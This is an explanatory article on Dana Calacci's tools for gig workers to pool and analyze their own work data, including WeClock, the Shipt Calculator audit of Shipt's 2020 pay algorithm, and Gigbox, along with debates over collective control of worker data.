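# Dana Calacci's worker data tools and the Gigbox project

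## Why gig workers lack data about their work, and the first tool, WeClock

Dana Calacci is a computing researcher at Pennsylvania State University who builds software that lets gig workers collect, pool and analyze records of their own work. Gig workers earn money job by job through an app, and US law usually classes them as independent contractors. The company behind the app, such as Uber or Shipt, assigns the jobs and sets the pay. Researchers call this company the platform. Since 2020 Calacci has worked on tools including WeClock, the Shipt Calculator, Gigbox, FairFare and FareShare. She completed her doctorate at the MIT Media Lab in 2023 with a dissertation, *Centering Communities in Research and Technology Design*, on how communities can use data about themselves. She then held a postdoctoral post at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy before becoming an assistant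 professor at Penn State. She also helps direct the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a collaboration that builds tools with workers to study how software affects their jobs. She published as Dan Calacci until about 2023.

### One delivery, two sets of records

Shipt, owned by the retailer Target, sends workers to stores to collect orders and deliver them to customers by car. A worker sees the order, her pay and any tip on her phone, but the company sees far more. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) reports that delivery and ride apps commonly collect work history, pay and tips, GPS traces, and data on how the worker uses the app. (Alex Pentland supervised Calacci's doctorate.) The platform holds these records for all its workers.

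Software also does much of what a dispatcher or foreman used to do. Researchers use the term algorithmic management for software that assigns, prices and rates work and disciplines workers. Calacci and Pentland draw on a study of Uber by Rosenblat and Stark, who found that its effects were often equivalent to those of "what most reasonable observers would define as a managed labor force", even if workers are independent under their contracts. Rosenblat and Stark traced part of that control to information asymmetry, because the platform has data on all workers and jobs while each worker sees only their own. In *Organizing in the End of Employment* (2022), Calacci argued that office and other knowledge workers are likely to face the same problem.

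This information gap matters most when a pay rule changes. Shipt at first paid $5 plus 7.5 percent of the order, as Calacci recorded in *Bargaining with the algorithm*, so any worker could check that a $100 order paid $12.50. In 2020 the company switched to an algorithm that weighs how busy the store is, how bad the traffic is and other factors, according to Marketplace's *An algorithm determines gig workers' pay* (2020).

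Suppose the app now pays a worker $11 for a $100 order. She knows she got $1.50 less than the old formula would have given her, but little else. The store may have been quiet that day, another worker across town may have earned $14 for an order of the same value, or $11 may be the new rate everywhere. Keeping a diary for a month would help her show that her own pay had fallen, but the company could reply that the new rule rewards longer jobs and that she happened to take short ones. To answer that, she needs records of other workers' orders. This is the reason for the interest in pooled data, which combines records from many workers to show patterns across them. Calacci and Pentland write that when the question is how a new algorithm affects workers' pay, "meaningful inferences simply cannot be made in the individual context."

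That holds for questions about a rule, but a single worker's records can still matter in a dispute about that worker. Uber deactivated one driver, removing their access to the app. To contest the decision, the nonprofit Worker Info Exchange compared the driver's location history with the activity on the phone.

### Where the records could come from

The oldest method is to ask workers directly, and surveys can capture experiences that no platform records. Khovanskaya, Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) add in *The Tools of Management* that surveys draw people into a campaign, because everyone who fills one in knows what they are sharing and why. But answers about a typical week are not detailed enough to work out how an algorithm prices individual orders. Screenshots of the pay screen are more precise, since they preserve the figure the app displayed for each job, and workers can take them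 without the company's help. However, they contain little information about the person who took them. Gizmodo noted that the Shipt screenshots came with no other information about the workers, so it was hard to know who was earning less or why.

A worker can also make a data subject access request, a legal demand that a company hand over the personal data it holds on them. *Challenging Worker Datafication*, Mateescu's 2023 guide from the research institute Data & Society, describes this right under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and under California's privacy law. Requests are useful because they reach records only the company has. In a 2021 European case, a court ordered Uber and the ride company Ola to share data that Worker Info Exchange had requested for drivers. But even a full reply contains only what management chose to record.

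Workers can use their phones to collect data without going through the company. A driver's phone can log the same routes that the platform logs, in more detail than any survey could. Khovanskaya and colleagues noted that workers play a smaller part in data collection when it is automatic, which raises problems of privacy and consent and makes it harder to keep them interested.

Payroll-data services are the newest of these sources. Firms such as Argyle gather workers' income, hours and reputation into ready-made records, so a worker group does not have to type in or photograph the information. However, Mateescu reports that Argyle has sold such data to payday lenders, among others.

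Platforms can also block some of these ways of getting data. In 2021, DoorDash delivery workers were using Para, an outside app that showed them tip information DoorDash's app hid. DoorDash changed its code during a strike over pay, and Para stopped working.

### The time-study precedent

Disputes over who measures work are much older than apps. In the early twentieth century, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor promoted "scientific management", in which engineers timed each step of a factory job with a stopwatch and used the results to set rates. Taylor's circle hoped these measurements would make wage bargaining unnecessary. Unions fought the method and later accepted it selectively. Khovanskaya and colleagues studied how unions did this by reading six American union manuals from 1942 to 1967.

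Unions first demanded the results of each time study, the original readings, and an explanation in plain language. They then checked these for mistakes. Management's engineers averaged their timings, so every slow reading they excluded as "abnormal" made the target harder to meet. A United Auto Workers manual told members to question each exclusion, and not to accept fumbling or dropping a part as a reason for one, since workers normally do both on the job. Unions that could not get the figures circulated wage surveys and had their own engineers try to reconstruct the incentive formula.

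Unions ran rival time studies only as a last resort. The studies were tedious and expensive, few unions had the trained staff, and the Auto Workers considered the stopwatch a "crooked yardstick" no matter who used it. These unions could also back their objections with a strike and a legal right to bargain. Gig workers have less leverage. Federal labor law does not give independent contractors the right to union representation that employees have, and platforms guard their pay algorithms as intellectual property. Khovanskaya and colleagues concluded that labor advocates would probably have to turn to the factory unions' last resort and gather the data themselves. Calacci and Pentland took up that conclusion and pointed out that nobody had shown how workers could do this in practice.

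### WeClock

An early attempt came from UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector unions. Christina Colclough, the federation's director of digitalisation, led its Young Workers' Lab. UNI Global Union's *redefining work* (2019) describes the lab's complaint that unions were relying on anecdotes to show that members missed breaks or worked beyond their paid hours. The lab proposed a kind of fitness tracker for the working day.

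Its technical advisers worried that unions would end up copying the surveillance they objected to, so they pressed for data collection to require each worker's explicit consent, address one concrete problem, last a short time and intrude as little as possible. In an example the lab gave, workers at a company are burning out, so the union and its members agree on a three-week study of breaks and sleep. Members install the app and consent to its use of the phone's motion sensors and the record of when the phone is on. After three weeks, each member looks at their own data and chooses whether to send it to the union in anonymized form, keep it or delete it. These are real limits, but the union would still be looking for signs that members woke at night to check email, which is much more personal than the information on a timesheet.

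The result was WeClock, which several groups helped develop. WeClock's *Privacy policy* (2021) credits the Guardian Project, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with support from UNI. *Unions and Digitalisation*, a resource list from Germany's Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, also names Okthanks as a partner. When the beta version came out during the pandemic, Andrew Pakes, research director of the British union Prospect, wrote in Bectu's *Workers taking control of our own data* that Prospect had tested early versions. Mozilla's Internet Health Report (2022) introduced Calacci as someone who had helped create the app, and in that interview she called it "a technology of resistance".

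WeClock uses a phone's existing sensors and functions to log location, movement, step count, which apps the worker uses and how the battery drains. The iPhone version can add heart rate from Apple's Health app if the worker agrees. WeClock also includes short surveys and work logs. By 2022 the Android version had a button for marking the start and end of a shift, so that an analyst could separate working hours from the rest of the day and compare them with pay or time spent standing. An Apple Watch version is for people who cannot take a phone into work, such as some warehouse staff.

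All of this stays on the worker's device unless the worker sends it to a person or organization of their choice. According to WeClock's policy, neither the Guardian Project nor UNI can see it, there is no outside tracking, and the worker can delete the data at any time. Before the app handles anything sensitive, such as health data, a dialogue box lets the worker opt in or out. The code is open source, so outsiders can inspect it and any union may adapt it.

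Privacy is weakest after the worker sends the data, because it then depends on whoever receives the file. According to the policy, WeClock's makers have no say over what an organization does with the tool. Removing names only partly protects workers, because a location trace that ends every night at the same address can identify the person who lives there. Data stewardship means deciding who holds a dataset, who may use it and for what. The app settles only who holds the data at the start and leaves the other decisions to each campaign.

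In *Towards Workers' Data Collectives*, Colclough (2020) outlined a body in which workers would pool their data, including WeClock records, under written statutes and an elected board. The statutes would define what the data could be used for and could ban some uses entirely, such as access by firms that help employers fight unions. She admitted that the legal structures for such a body did not yet exist.

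Her essay also has the most specific account of WeClock data in use. Workers in New York tried the app, and Calacci analyzed their records to show how often they came within six feet of one another on the same day, the distance that mattered for Covid-19. The example shows why pooling data is useful, since one person's location log doesn't record how near a colleague stood. Phone location is often off by several yards, though, so if the distances came from GPS, they must have been rough. Colclough offered the analysis as an example of what a union could do with such data, and she did not report that any workplace changed because of it.

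Other uses of WeClock are documented only briefly. In the Internet Health Report interview, Calacci mentioned "a few pilots" with unions across the United States and a workshop with union leaders in the Global South, who were collecting workers' locations and hours as evidence of wage theft. She discussed the workshop again in a July 2022 talk at a hacker conference, *How to Bargain With a Black Box*. In neither account did she mention unions winning back pay or changing an agreement. Without reported results, the case for WeClock rests mostly on its design, though the data may still have been useful to those unions.

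An employer could easily dispute evidence of missed breaks based on how long a phone stayed still, although UNI Global Union promised that this evidence would be "indisputable." A phone stays still in a locker while its owner moves around at work, and in the pocket of someone standing guard at a door. Sensor logs are better evidence when combined with the worker's own record of the shift, which makes the 2022 shift button important.

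Calacci acknowledged that most workers and organizers (people, often workers themselves, who build a group to campaign for better conditions) have no training in data analysis, and that a small team cannot make apps as polished as those from companies with huge engineering departments. *Empowering workers with data* (2024), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, describes a workshop where German worker representatives raised similar problems. Many did not know what data or methods were available to them, and they struggled to get existing data from management.

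WeClock was not well suited to gig work. Its privacy policy describes it as a response to the needs of "independent workers", but Calacci said in 2022 that it was "more oriented towards traditional working contexts". The tracker logs where a person goes and for how long. Delivery workers usually have a more pressing need to know the price of each order, which motion sensors can't detect.

The app was still on Apple's App Store in May 2026, though there is little sign that anyone is maintaining it. The App Store's *WeClock* listing in December 2025 had a 2020 copyright line, a single user rating and a minimum requirement of iOS 13.2, which Apple released in 2019. Evidence that the Android version is still available is weaker, because Android-Stats' *WeClock* page, a third-party record of the listing, dates from December 2024.

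## The Shipt Calculator, 2020

Shipt phased in its new pay algorithm, which workers called V2, over most of 2020. Some workers moved to it early in the year, while others stayed on the old formula of $5 plus 7.5 percent of the order until the autumn. The company said V2 paid for effort instead of the value of the groceries. That aim is defensible, because the old formula paid the same for a $200 order whether it was one coffee machine or forty bags of food.

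Workers could see very little of how Shipt measured effort. The app showed an estimated pay range for each order and guaranteed only the lower end, according to a letter Human Rights Watch (2020) sent the company that September. *California Proposition 22 Threatens Gig Workers Rights* (Human Rights Watch, 2020) reports that Shipt called its pay model "proprietary" and would not disclose how much delivery time, distance, or the number and weight of the items counted. Weight may not have counted at all. When Gizmodo asked about an enormous order of detergent, Shipt replied that it was still "exploring how we can consider weight going forward."

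### From screenshots to a bot

Willy Solis, who had delivered for Shipt in Texas since 2019, was one of many workers comparing notes on Facebook. He and others started a private group, the SHIpT List, which had nearly 3,000 members by November 2020, according to Modern Retail's *Shipt shoppers are the latest entrants in the growing gig workers rights* (2020). They got help from the Gig Workers Collective, a nonprofit that grew out of a Facebook group of Instacart workers. Solis estimated that his hourly pay had dropped by nearly 30 percent. Marketplace's *Shipt gig workers boycott new pay algorithm* reported similar complaints from cities where Shipt was piloting V2, and said nobody outside the company could verify them.

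Shipt's app let workers scroll through their past jobs but had no way to export them, so organizers asked workers for screenshots and typed each order into a spreadsheet. They marked an order as V2 if the pay did not match the old formula. Many workers had hundreds of orders, and the typing took so long that organizers had no time to tell individual contributors what their records showed.

Coworker.org, a nonprofit that supports workers' campaigns, was part of this effort and brought in Calacci, then a doctoral student at MIT. She wrote a script that could read the screenshots, then offered the organizers a choice between a website and a text-message bot. Calacci and Pentland write that the organizers strongly preferred the bot because many gig workers have no desktop computer and a bot would be easier to maintain. The organizers also asked workers individually what they wanted to know and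 brought their questions to meetings with the researchers. Together they decided to use the data to find out how Shipt was rolling out V2, how much it changed pay and for how many people, whether some workers lost more than others, and what everyone earned per hour.

### How the Calculator worked

A worker started by texting any message to the Calculator's phone number. The bot asked for the metropolitan area where she mostly worked, then invited her to send screenshots of her job history. Tesseract, an open-source text-recognition program, extracted the details of each order, including its total, the pay, the tip and the delivery date. The bot stored these as a structured record and texted her to confirm that it had read the images.

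Once a worker had contributed ten orders (Shipt calls them "shops"), she could text commands for information about her own pay:

- PAY returned her average pay per order without tips, the number of orders that Shipt had paid under V2, and what she would have earned under the old formula. In one sample reply, V2 had set the pay for 13 of 26 orders, and the worker averaged $16.99 an order where the old formula would have given $17.87.
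- TIPS returned her average tip and the share of her pay that came from tips.
- METRO returned the average pay per order and per week in her area, provided at least ten other workers there had signed up.
- EXPORT sent a temporary link to a spreadsheet file of her records.

With PAY, the bot could work out one worker's gain or loss from her screenshots alone, because Shipt had published the old formula. She needed other people's records only to find out whether her case was typical. Shipt is an unusually easy case because most pay algorithms have no published predecessor to compare them with.

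The bot did not log these requests, so it is unclear how much workers valued the replies. Forty-seven percent of the workers sent all their screenshots in a single day.

### Who could see the records

At first the bot saved orders in Google Sheets, where organizers could view them directly. After several hundred screenshots, it was clear that Sheets could not handle the thousands the audit needed, so Calacci moved the records to Firebase, a Google database. Organizers could no longer view the records directly, so she gave them an export command with a password that changed daily. The download links expired after a few hours to reduce the chance that anyone outside the core group would use them.

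Calacci and Pentland describe this export in two ways. They first say that it contains "aggregate information from all workers" and that only the researchers have full access. A few paragraphs later, they say the command allows "exports of all worker data for organizers". The notes published with the code, *Shipt Calculator*, fit the second description better, since they mention a password for anyone who should be able to "export all the data", but they don't list the fields in the file. The difference between aggregate and full data matters to a worker whose only income came from Shipt, because a full set of her orders would reveal roughly what she earned and when she worked.

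The sign-up page, Coworker.org's *Shopper Transparency Calculator 2.0* (2020), promised workers that the project would never share their phone numbers with a third party, but Twilio, a commercial messaging service, carried the texts and so had to handle the numbers, and Google stored the records. The page also promised to use workers' data "for research purposes only", but the organizers' export was partly for campaigning. The same page did tell workers that the project supported "efforts for transparency and fairness".

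Workers could also erase their data by sending the bot a DELETE command, which, according to the August 2020 sign-up page, "clears your history completely". Calacci and Pentland list secure deletion as a design goal but describe only the export command. The DELETE command could hardly have removed records from a file that an organizer had already downloaded.

The ten-worker minimum for METRO made it hard to work out one person's pay from a local average. None of these protections gave workers a vote on what happened to the pooled data, and Calacci and Pentland acknowledge that workers did not own it. Calacci returned to that problem with Gigbox.

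### Checking V2 against the old formula

An algorithmic audit tests what an undisclosed algorithm does by comparing its inputs and outputs. For their audit, Calacci and Pentland used each order's total to calculate what the old formula would have paid, then compared that with the actual pay. They labeled the order V1 if the two amounts matched and V2 if they didn't.

In one order from their data, the customer bought $170.03 of goods. The old formula gives $5 plus $12.75, or $17.75, which is exactly what the worker received, so this was a V1 order. In another, the customer bought $187.55 of goods, for which the old formula gives $19.07. The worker received $14.00, which is $5.07 less, so this was a V2 order.

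Calculating both payments for the same order is better than comparing average pay for the two groups of orders, because it rules out differences between the orders themselves. V2 orders paid $13.58 on average and V1 orders $12.36, but that gap could exist only because customers placed larger orders later in the year.

The labels still depend on the bot reading each screenshot correctly. It sometimes dropped a digit, turning a $16 payment into $6, and an error like this would make a V1 order look like a V2 order with a big pay cut. To catch these mistakes, the researchers kept only orders where the pay and the tip added up to the total payout. That check cannot detect a misread order total. Suppose a $100 order correctly paid $12.50 under the old formula, but the bot read the total as $160. The formula would then give $17, and the audit would wrongly record a V2 order and a $4.50 loss. Errors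 in the other direction would create false raises. Calacci and Pentland tested the bot on sample screenshots and fixed problems that workers reported, but they give no error rate for the final data.

By October 2020 the Calculator had received 5,684 orders from 201 workers. The researchers removed inconsistent records, payouts above $55 before tips, orders above $500, and workers with fewer than ten orders. That left 5,271 orders from 140 workers, and 3,119 of those orders were V2. For the pay analysis, they also excluded orders from before late July, when there were fewer submissions and average pay varied more. They don't state how many orders remained.

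### Who gained and who lost

On average, V2 paid workers $0.57 more per order than the old formula would have. Calacci and Pentland call this an 8 percent increase, but their other figures give a little over 4 percent. If the average V2 order paid $13.58, the old formula would have paid about $13.01. Averaging each worker's own percentage change could give a different number, but they do not mention doing so.

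Individual results varied widely around the average. About 41 percent of workers earned less under V2 (the paper also gives 42 percent in one place), and half of those lost at least 10 percent. The same people tended to lose week after week from August to October. Calacci and Pentland took this as a sign that something about V2 "punished certain shoppers over others", but they found no pattern by state and had no other information about the workers to test.

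A less troubling possible explanation for part of this is that some workers regularly delivered expensive orders that took little effort, perhaps because of the stores near them. Any rule that paid for effort would cut their pay every week, even if it measured effort perfectly. To distinguish this from a faulty algorithm, the researchers would have needed each order's item count, driving distance and completion time. The audit can show who lost money, but not whether Shipt's claim about effort was true.

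The 41 percent figure first appeared in Coworker.org's *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (October 2020), a campaign report published two years before the academic paper and based on a different selection of the records. Coworker.org described a database of 6,503 data points from 213 workers, while Calacci's own write-up of the analysis covers a smaller group.

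| Source | Records | Workers | Share earning less | Average change per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coworker.org, 2020 | 6,503 data points | 213 | 41% | "slightly more" |
| Calacci, 2020 | 3,475 orders since August 20 | 94 | 41% | +$0.99 |
| Calacci and Pentland, 2022 | 5,271 orders | 140 | 41% or 42% | +$0.57 |

These sets of contributors overlap, so the similar percentages are not three independent confirmations. The campaign report also warned that things were getting worse, with 60 percent of workers earning less in the most recent week. That claim rests on only one week of data, and the 2022 paper does not repeat it.

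A bigger problem is that the sample may have overrepresented workers whose pay had fallen. Organizers recruited workers through forums and social media during a campaign against V2, and the sign-up page said that V2 "often pays workers much less". Someone whose pay had just fallen had more reason to send in screenshots than someone who had received a raise. The share of all Shipt workers who lost pay could therefore be well below 41 percent. Calacci and Pentland put the workforce at 200,000 and admit that their sample was tiny by comparison. Coworker.org, however, referred to "40% of Workers" in its headline and "2 in 5 workers" in its text, as if the contributors represented everyone.

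Even so, the audit is good evidence that V2 cut some workers' pay while raising the average. That conclusion doesn't require a representative sample, and a few misread screenshots are unlikely to explain losses for the same workers every week.

The records also show that Shipt introduced V2 unevenly. Some workers had V2 orders as early as February, and by June more than half of orders were V2. A few workers went back and forth between the two systems. Calacci and Pentland found workers still on the old formula in mid-October, which seems to conflict with Shipt's statement that it had switched the whole country by the end of September.

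### Hourly pay

Estimating hourly pay was much harder, because the screenshots gave delivery times but not when a worker started or stopped working. Calacci and Pentland treated the time between the first and last delivery of the day as one shift. By this measure, the average shift lasted 8.2 hours and an order took about 1.1 hours. In 35 percent of shifts, pay before tips was below the state's minimum wage. In Ohio, the median under V2 was $7.57 an hour, below the state minimum of $8.70.

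The researchers say these numbers are rough. If a worker took a long lunch or spent the afternoon on another app, her hourly pay would look lower than it was. Counting from the first delivery has the opposite effect because it leaves out the time she spent shopping for that order, and the estimates do not subtract fuel or other costs. The paper also reports that 29 percent of workers had at least one shift below the minimum. Both figures can be right only if those workers put in at least 35 percent of all shifts, which is possible if their records covered more days of work than other workers' did.

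Tips averaged about $10 an order, nearly as much as Shipt's own pay, although 26 percent of orders had no tip. Because Shipt treated its workers as independent contractors, minimum wage laws did not protect them. The comparison with the minimum wage is useful for showing how low the pay could go, but it doesn't establish that Shipt broke the law.

Shipt told Human Rights Watch that workers earned an average of $21.97 per order in September 2020, including tips and occasional bonuses. Human Rights Watch could not convert this into an hourly wage because it did not know how long an average order took.

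### Shipt's reply and the walkout

Coworker.org published its findings on October 15, 2020, two days before a planned walkout. Workers pledged to take no orders from October 17 to 19 and asked customers not to place any. Their main demand was a return to the old pay formula, and they also wanted Shipt to fix the faults that had kept tips from reaching them, according to Gizmodo's *Shipt's 'Effort-Based' Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows*. On the last day, organizers planned to read workers' letters outside Target's headquarters in Minneapolis.

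Shipt did not really dispute the audit's main finding. According to Business Insider's *Workers for Target-owned Shipt are walking off the job* (2020), Molly Snyder, Shipt's chief communications officer, said that V2 had not changed average pay but that some workers may have seen a decline. The disagreement was over whether the average was the right measure. Drew Ambrogi, who worked on the study at Coworker.org, told Gizmodo that a change could not count as a raise if it cut pay for 40 percent of workers.

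A month later, a spokesperson told Modern Retail that the study seemed to come from "a very small number of self-identified individuals". The criticism is fair, but Shipt had pay records for its entire workforce and could have published the share of workers who lost money.

The walkout did not persuade Shipt to back down. Snyder said that the company had "more shoppers than ever before" working that weekend and that V2 was "the right one for the company". The number of shoppers working is weak evidence of how many people joined the protest, since Shipt brought on 100,000 new workers around that time.

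Solis later told NELP, the National Employment Law Project, that "we didn't get them to change the pay structure." The organizers did get Shipt to start offering some pay to workers who caught Covid-19, and thousands of workers in Texas got missing tips back after members of the Facebook group pooled information to show that tips were disappearing. Shipt had acknowledged the tip errors in August, so the Calculator's October findings cannot explain the returned tips.

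Missing tips were probably easier to contest than lower pay. If a customer confirms that she left a $10 tip and the worker never received it, the company clearly owes someone $10. Shipt was free to set its own rates, so it didn't owe workers the difference when V2 paid them less. Better data could prove that loss, but workers still needed a way to pressure Shipt to address it.

Calacci told the story again in IEEE Spectrum in 2024. An excerpt in Slashdot's *Shipt's Pay Algorithm Squeezed Gig Workers. They Fought Back* credits workers with "creating transparency despite a corporation's wishes". The workers learned how V2 had changed their pay, which Shipt had not told them, but they did not learn how V2 calculated it. Calacci and Pentland never tried to reconstruct the formula.

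The researchers also wanted to leave workers with a tool they could use again, which is one aim of what they call Digital Workerism. They made the code public, but by 2022 no worker group had adopted the Calculator without researchers' help. Setting it up and analyzing the results required someone who could program, and workers had to photograph their own pay screens. In later tools, Calacci tried to remove that last step by collecting data automatically.

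## Gigbox and the case for collective control of worker data, 2020 to 2023

Gigbox was Calacci's attempt at a tool that gig workers could use every day, whichever apps they worked for. On the project's page at the MIT Media Lab, Calacci used the name for "a collection of tools and projects" that would help workers pool their data. The lab described the Shipt bot as a pilot for such tools. Gigbox was also the name of a phone app and of a project that the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, funded in 2023.

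### What the app recorded

Many delivery workers switch between apps during the day, and each app shows them only its own jobs. Gigbox put those jobs in one place. It tracked a worker's shifts and location, calculated mileage with an open-source routing program, and recorded pay, tips, expenses and time spent waiting for work.

Calacci told the Internet Health Report in 2022 that Gigbox would show workers figures such as their average pay per mile and their pay after expenses. These figures can change which app looks better. Suppose a worker earns $100 on one app for five hours and 80 miles of driving, and $72 on another for four hours and 24 miles. The first app pays $20 an hour and the second $18, but if each mile costs her 50 cents, she keeps $12 an hour from the first and $15 from the second.

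The notes Calacci posted with the code, also titled *Gigbox*, list several more ambitious functions. Gigbox would read screenshots automatically, map where a worker got her best tips, and show anonymous averages of other workers' pay in her area. Some of these may have been only plans. Work on reading screenshots had probably begun, since the software inventory in Ecosyste.ms' *dcalacci / gigbox* includes the text-recognition program that the Shipt bot used. It is less clear whether workers ever saw the local averages, the only one of these functions that depended on pooled data.

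Gigbox also handled data differently from WeClock, which kept everything on the phone until the worker sent it somewhere. The inventory shows that Gigbox had a server with software for storing locations. Calacci promised workers that the project would never sell their data and would share it only with their explicit permission. She also told them that MIT's Institutional Review Board, which oversees the ethics of research on people, governed the data. The app's code includes a component for capturing signatures, perhaps for research consent forms. Her notes contain nothing on how long MIT would keep the records or whether a worker could withdraw them after sharing.

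Anyone could use and adapt the Gigbox code, but Calacci added a license term, the Commons Clause, to stop companies from selling it. She did this because Gigbox was a complete product, so a company could easily have taken it and charged workers for it. Some programmers would not call software with a restriction on sales open source.

### The pause and the Workers' Algorithm Observatory

Calacci later paused development to work on other parts of her doctoral research, though she continued some testing with workers. She advised anyone who wanted to track their pay to use Driver's Seat, a cooperative whose members pool their driving records. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Gigbox* (2025), a directory entry, gives 2022 as the year the project closed and links to a post about the beta being on hold. In July 2026 the guide listed the project as "put to rest".

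The same directory lists a Mozilla grant dated January 2023, after the project had supposedly closed. Mozilla Foundation's *Auditing AI* (2023), the award announcement from that March, names Gigbox as one of eight projects that would each receive up to $50,000. The most likely explanation is that the MIT beta stopped in 2022 and the grant supported a new phase under the same name.

The recipient was the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, then based at Princeton. According to *Gigbox*, an undated Mozilla Foundation profile, the Observatory grew out of work by Calacci and Danny Spitzberg, who both studied tools that communities could run themselves. Samantha Dalal, who took a sociological approach to technology in gig work, joined them. Dalal said earlier research had often sidelined workers and produced results of little value to them. She wanted the Observatory to be "the conduit for them to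 lead the investigations."

The profile describes the app as "already built" and community building as the harder part still to come. The team was recruiting through contacts among rideshare organizers and asking workers which questions they wanted answered. Dalal said the team would then work out which of those questions its data could address. A drawback of building the app first is that its focus on shifts and mileage limits which questions it can help answer. If drivers mainly wanted to know why Uber deactivates accounts, a mileage log would be little help.

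Mozilla's profile includes no user count and no findings from Gigbox data, so Gigbox is better evidence of what Calacci wanted to build than of what such an app can achieve. The Observatory later built FairFare, a separate tool for rideshare drivers.

### From access to a say

Calacci developed the argument behind Gigbox in several papers from 2022 and 2023. The argument starts with how platforms describe work in their own records. The Internet Health Report (2020) describes the case of James Farrar, a London Uber driver who later co-founded a drivers' union. During his legal exchanges with Uber, he discovered that the company kept a hidden profile of him with tags such as "missed eta" and "negative attitude". Uber had given him tags like these for turning down work he expected to be unprofitable and for asking it to refund an airport parking fee. His own records would have shown the same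 events as a low price and an unpaid expense.

Calacci and Pentland argue that company data keeps this slant even when many workers combine their files. That is a good reason for workers to keep their own records. But Farrar could not have found the tags with a phone tracker, so workers also need the company's records.

Calacci and Jake Stein, a computer scientist then at Oxford, argue in *From access to understanding* (2023) that data protection law fails workers because it treats them as individuals with an interest in privacy. They write that workers want data about their jobs mainly to gain more control at work. A platform could comply with an access law by sending every driver a complete personal file, but the drivers would still have to find one another and combine their files before they could judge a new pay rule.

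Others are more hopeful about existing law. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Worker Data Rights* (2025) finds "untapped potential" in the GDPR for workers' representatives to enforce these rights collectively. The two positions are partly compatible. A union can coordinate a thousand individual requests, but doing so doesn't give it a legal right to vote on the pay rule.

The third step in Calacci's argument is that workers need pooled data and their own means of studying it. In *Organizing in the End of Employment*, she argued that access to information is crucial to labor organizing and urged researchers to take up what she called Digital Workerism. The name comes from *operaismo*, or workerism, a movement in 1960s Italy whose members studied factories together with the people who worked in them. They called a study of one urgent workplace dispute a "hot inquiry" and hoped it would lead workers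 to make research a lasting habit. Other scholars had already applied workerism to digital work, and Calacci and Pentland added that it should include building software.

They set two requirements:

- Workers must devise the questions, which need not be about algorithms. One of the paper's examples is whether everyone gets enough break time.
- The research must leave workers better able to investigate again, ideally with tools they can run without researchers.

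The Shipt audit met the first requirement but not the second, because no worker group had taken over the bot. Gigbox was a better candidate for long-term use, but it stalled when its main developer turned to other work.

Calacci and Stein want workers to have a say in decisions as well as information, with data rules at work set largely through co-determination. Under co-determination, management must reach agreement with workers' representatives on certain decisions. German works councils, for instance, have this right over technology that monitors employees. Drivers with the same right could negotiate over a pay algorithm before the platform introduced it, instead of collecting screenshots afterward to measure the harm.

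*Building Dreams beyond Labor* (2023), a magazine essay by Calacci, opens with film and television writers preparing to negotiate with the studios in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. According to Princeton CITP, where she was a fellow, she argues that workers, practitioners and researchers have more power over the direction of AI than earlier discussions suggested. The writers went on strike that year and won contract limits on the use of AI. Their success is good evidence that workers can influence how companies use a new technology, but weaker evidence for data tools, because the writers already had a recognized union that could stop production and most gig workers have no such union.

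In her dissertation, Calacci also applied the same concern outside the workplace. Besides the Shipt audit, she studied income segregation in cities and the racialized use of a "neighborhood watch" social network. In each case, companies held more data about a community than its members could get or analyze.

### Who should hold the pooled data

Calacci and Pentland consider two legal forms for managing pooled data, cooperatives and data trusts. Co-determination, by contrast, gives workers influence over data that the company holds.

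If a city wanted to buy drivers' trip records to plan its roads, drivers in a cooperative could set the policy on sales and share the income, because they own the organization. Driver's Seat, a cooperative owned and governed by its members, sold findings about traffic and travel to planners and transport agencies. In a data trust, a trustee with a legal duty to the drivers would decide whether the sale served their interests. Under co-determination, the drivers' representatives would negotiate with Uber over whether it could sell the records it had collected.

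Cooperatives, trusts and co-determination each have a practical difficulty. Calacci and Pentland point out that a cooperative is expected to pay its members dividends, so it needs to profit from their data. That could encourage it to collect or sell more than its members would like. By 2024 Driver's Seat had come under the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, according to *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability* (2024). A trust avoids the need for dividends, but someone must still pay for the trustee and the computers. Co-determination needs an employer willing or legally bound to negotiate, and US law gives independent contractors no general right to that.

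Workers may also disagree about what they want. In a 2023 study, *‘You are you and the app. There’s nobody else.’*, Stein, Vizgirda and colleagues showed eleven platform workers the list of data fields that Uber uses to answer access requests. The workers rearranged the fields to suit their needs, weighed privacy against usefulness, and described the organization they would trust to run a shared database. Their plans often conflicted, and their limits on who should see the data were "highly variable and deeply personal".

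Eleven people are too few to show how common each view is, but the disagreements are a problem for any plan with a single set of rules. Stein and colleagues propose tools that would let small groups set up their own arrangements instead of handing control to one central trust. Twenty drivers can agree on rules more easily than twenty thousand can, but they have less data and so can answer far fewer questions about an algorithm.

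### Dependence on researchers

Critics can fairly object that Calacci's projects moved workers' data from a company to a university. Calacci and Pentland call their reliance on researchers to analyze the data "a major weakness". They also cite the sociologist Karen Gregory's concern about the power researchers have over workers in such projects. Gigbox had the same weakness, since MIT's ethics board set the rules for its data.

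Calacci and Pentland's proposed remedy is software that organizers can use without programming. They acknowledge that the university's strict consent rules would no longer apply once a worker group ran the tool by itself. The group would have to write and enforce its own rules.

Doing without researchers may also be unrealistic. In *Digital worker inquiry and the critical potential of participatory worker data science*, Gallagher, Gregory and Karabaliev examined three initiatives by food distribution workers in Scotland. They looked at the obstacles workers met when investigating the systems that controlled them, and at how collaborative research could help. A more achievable goal is probably for workers to control the questions and the data while paying or persuading specialists to help, much as a union hires a lawyer.

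### A new source of surveillance

Pooled records could also hurt the workers who contribute them. A database of drivers' locations, earnings and links to a campaign would help a company find out who was organizing. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which Calacci co-wrote, examines how digital technology helps employers fight unions. Mateescu describes a tension, which every worker-run tracker faces, between treating data technology as a tool of oppression and using data to learn about the workplace.

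In 2020, Calacci told the Internet Health Report that some projects profess concern for privacy "but then still go on to collect as much data as possible". In 2022, she advised other developers to make sure people could delete their data. Collecting less is a stronger protection, because nobody can leak or seize a record that doesn't exist, but it limits what the group can find out. Gigbox needed locations to calculate mileage, and without mileage it could not have shown workers their pay after expenses.

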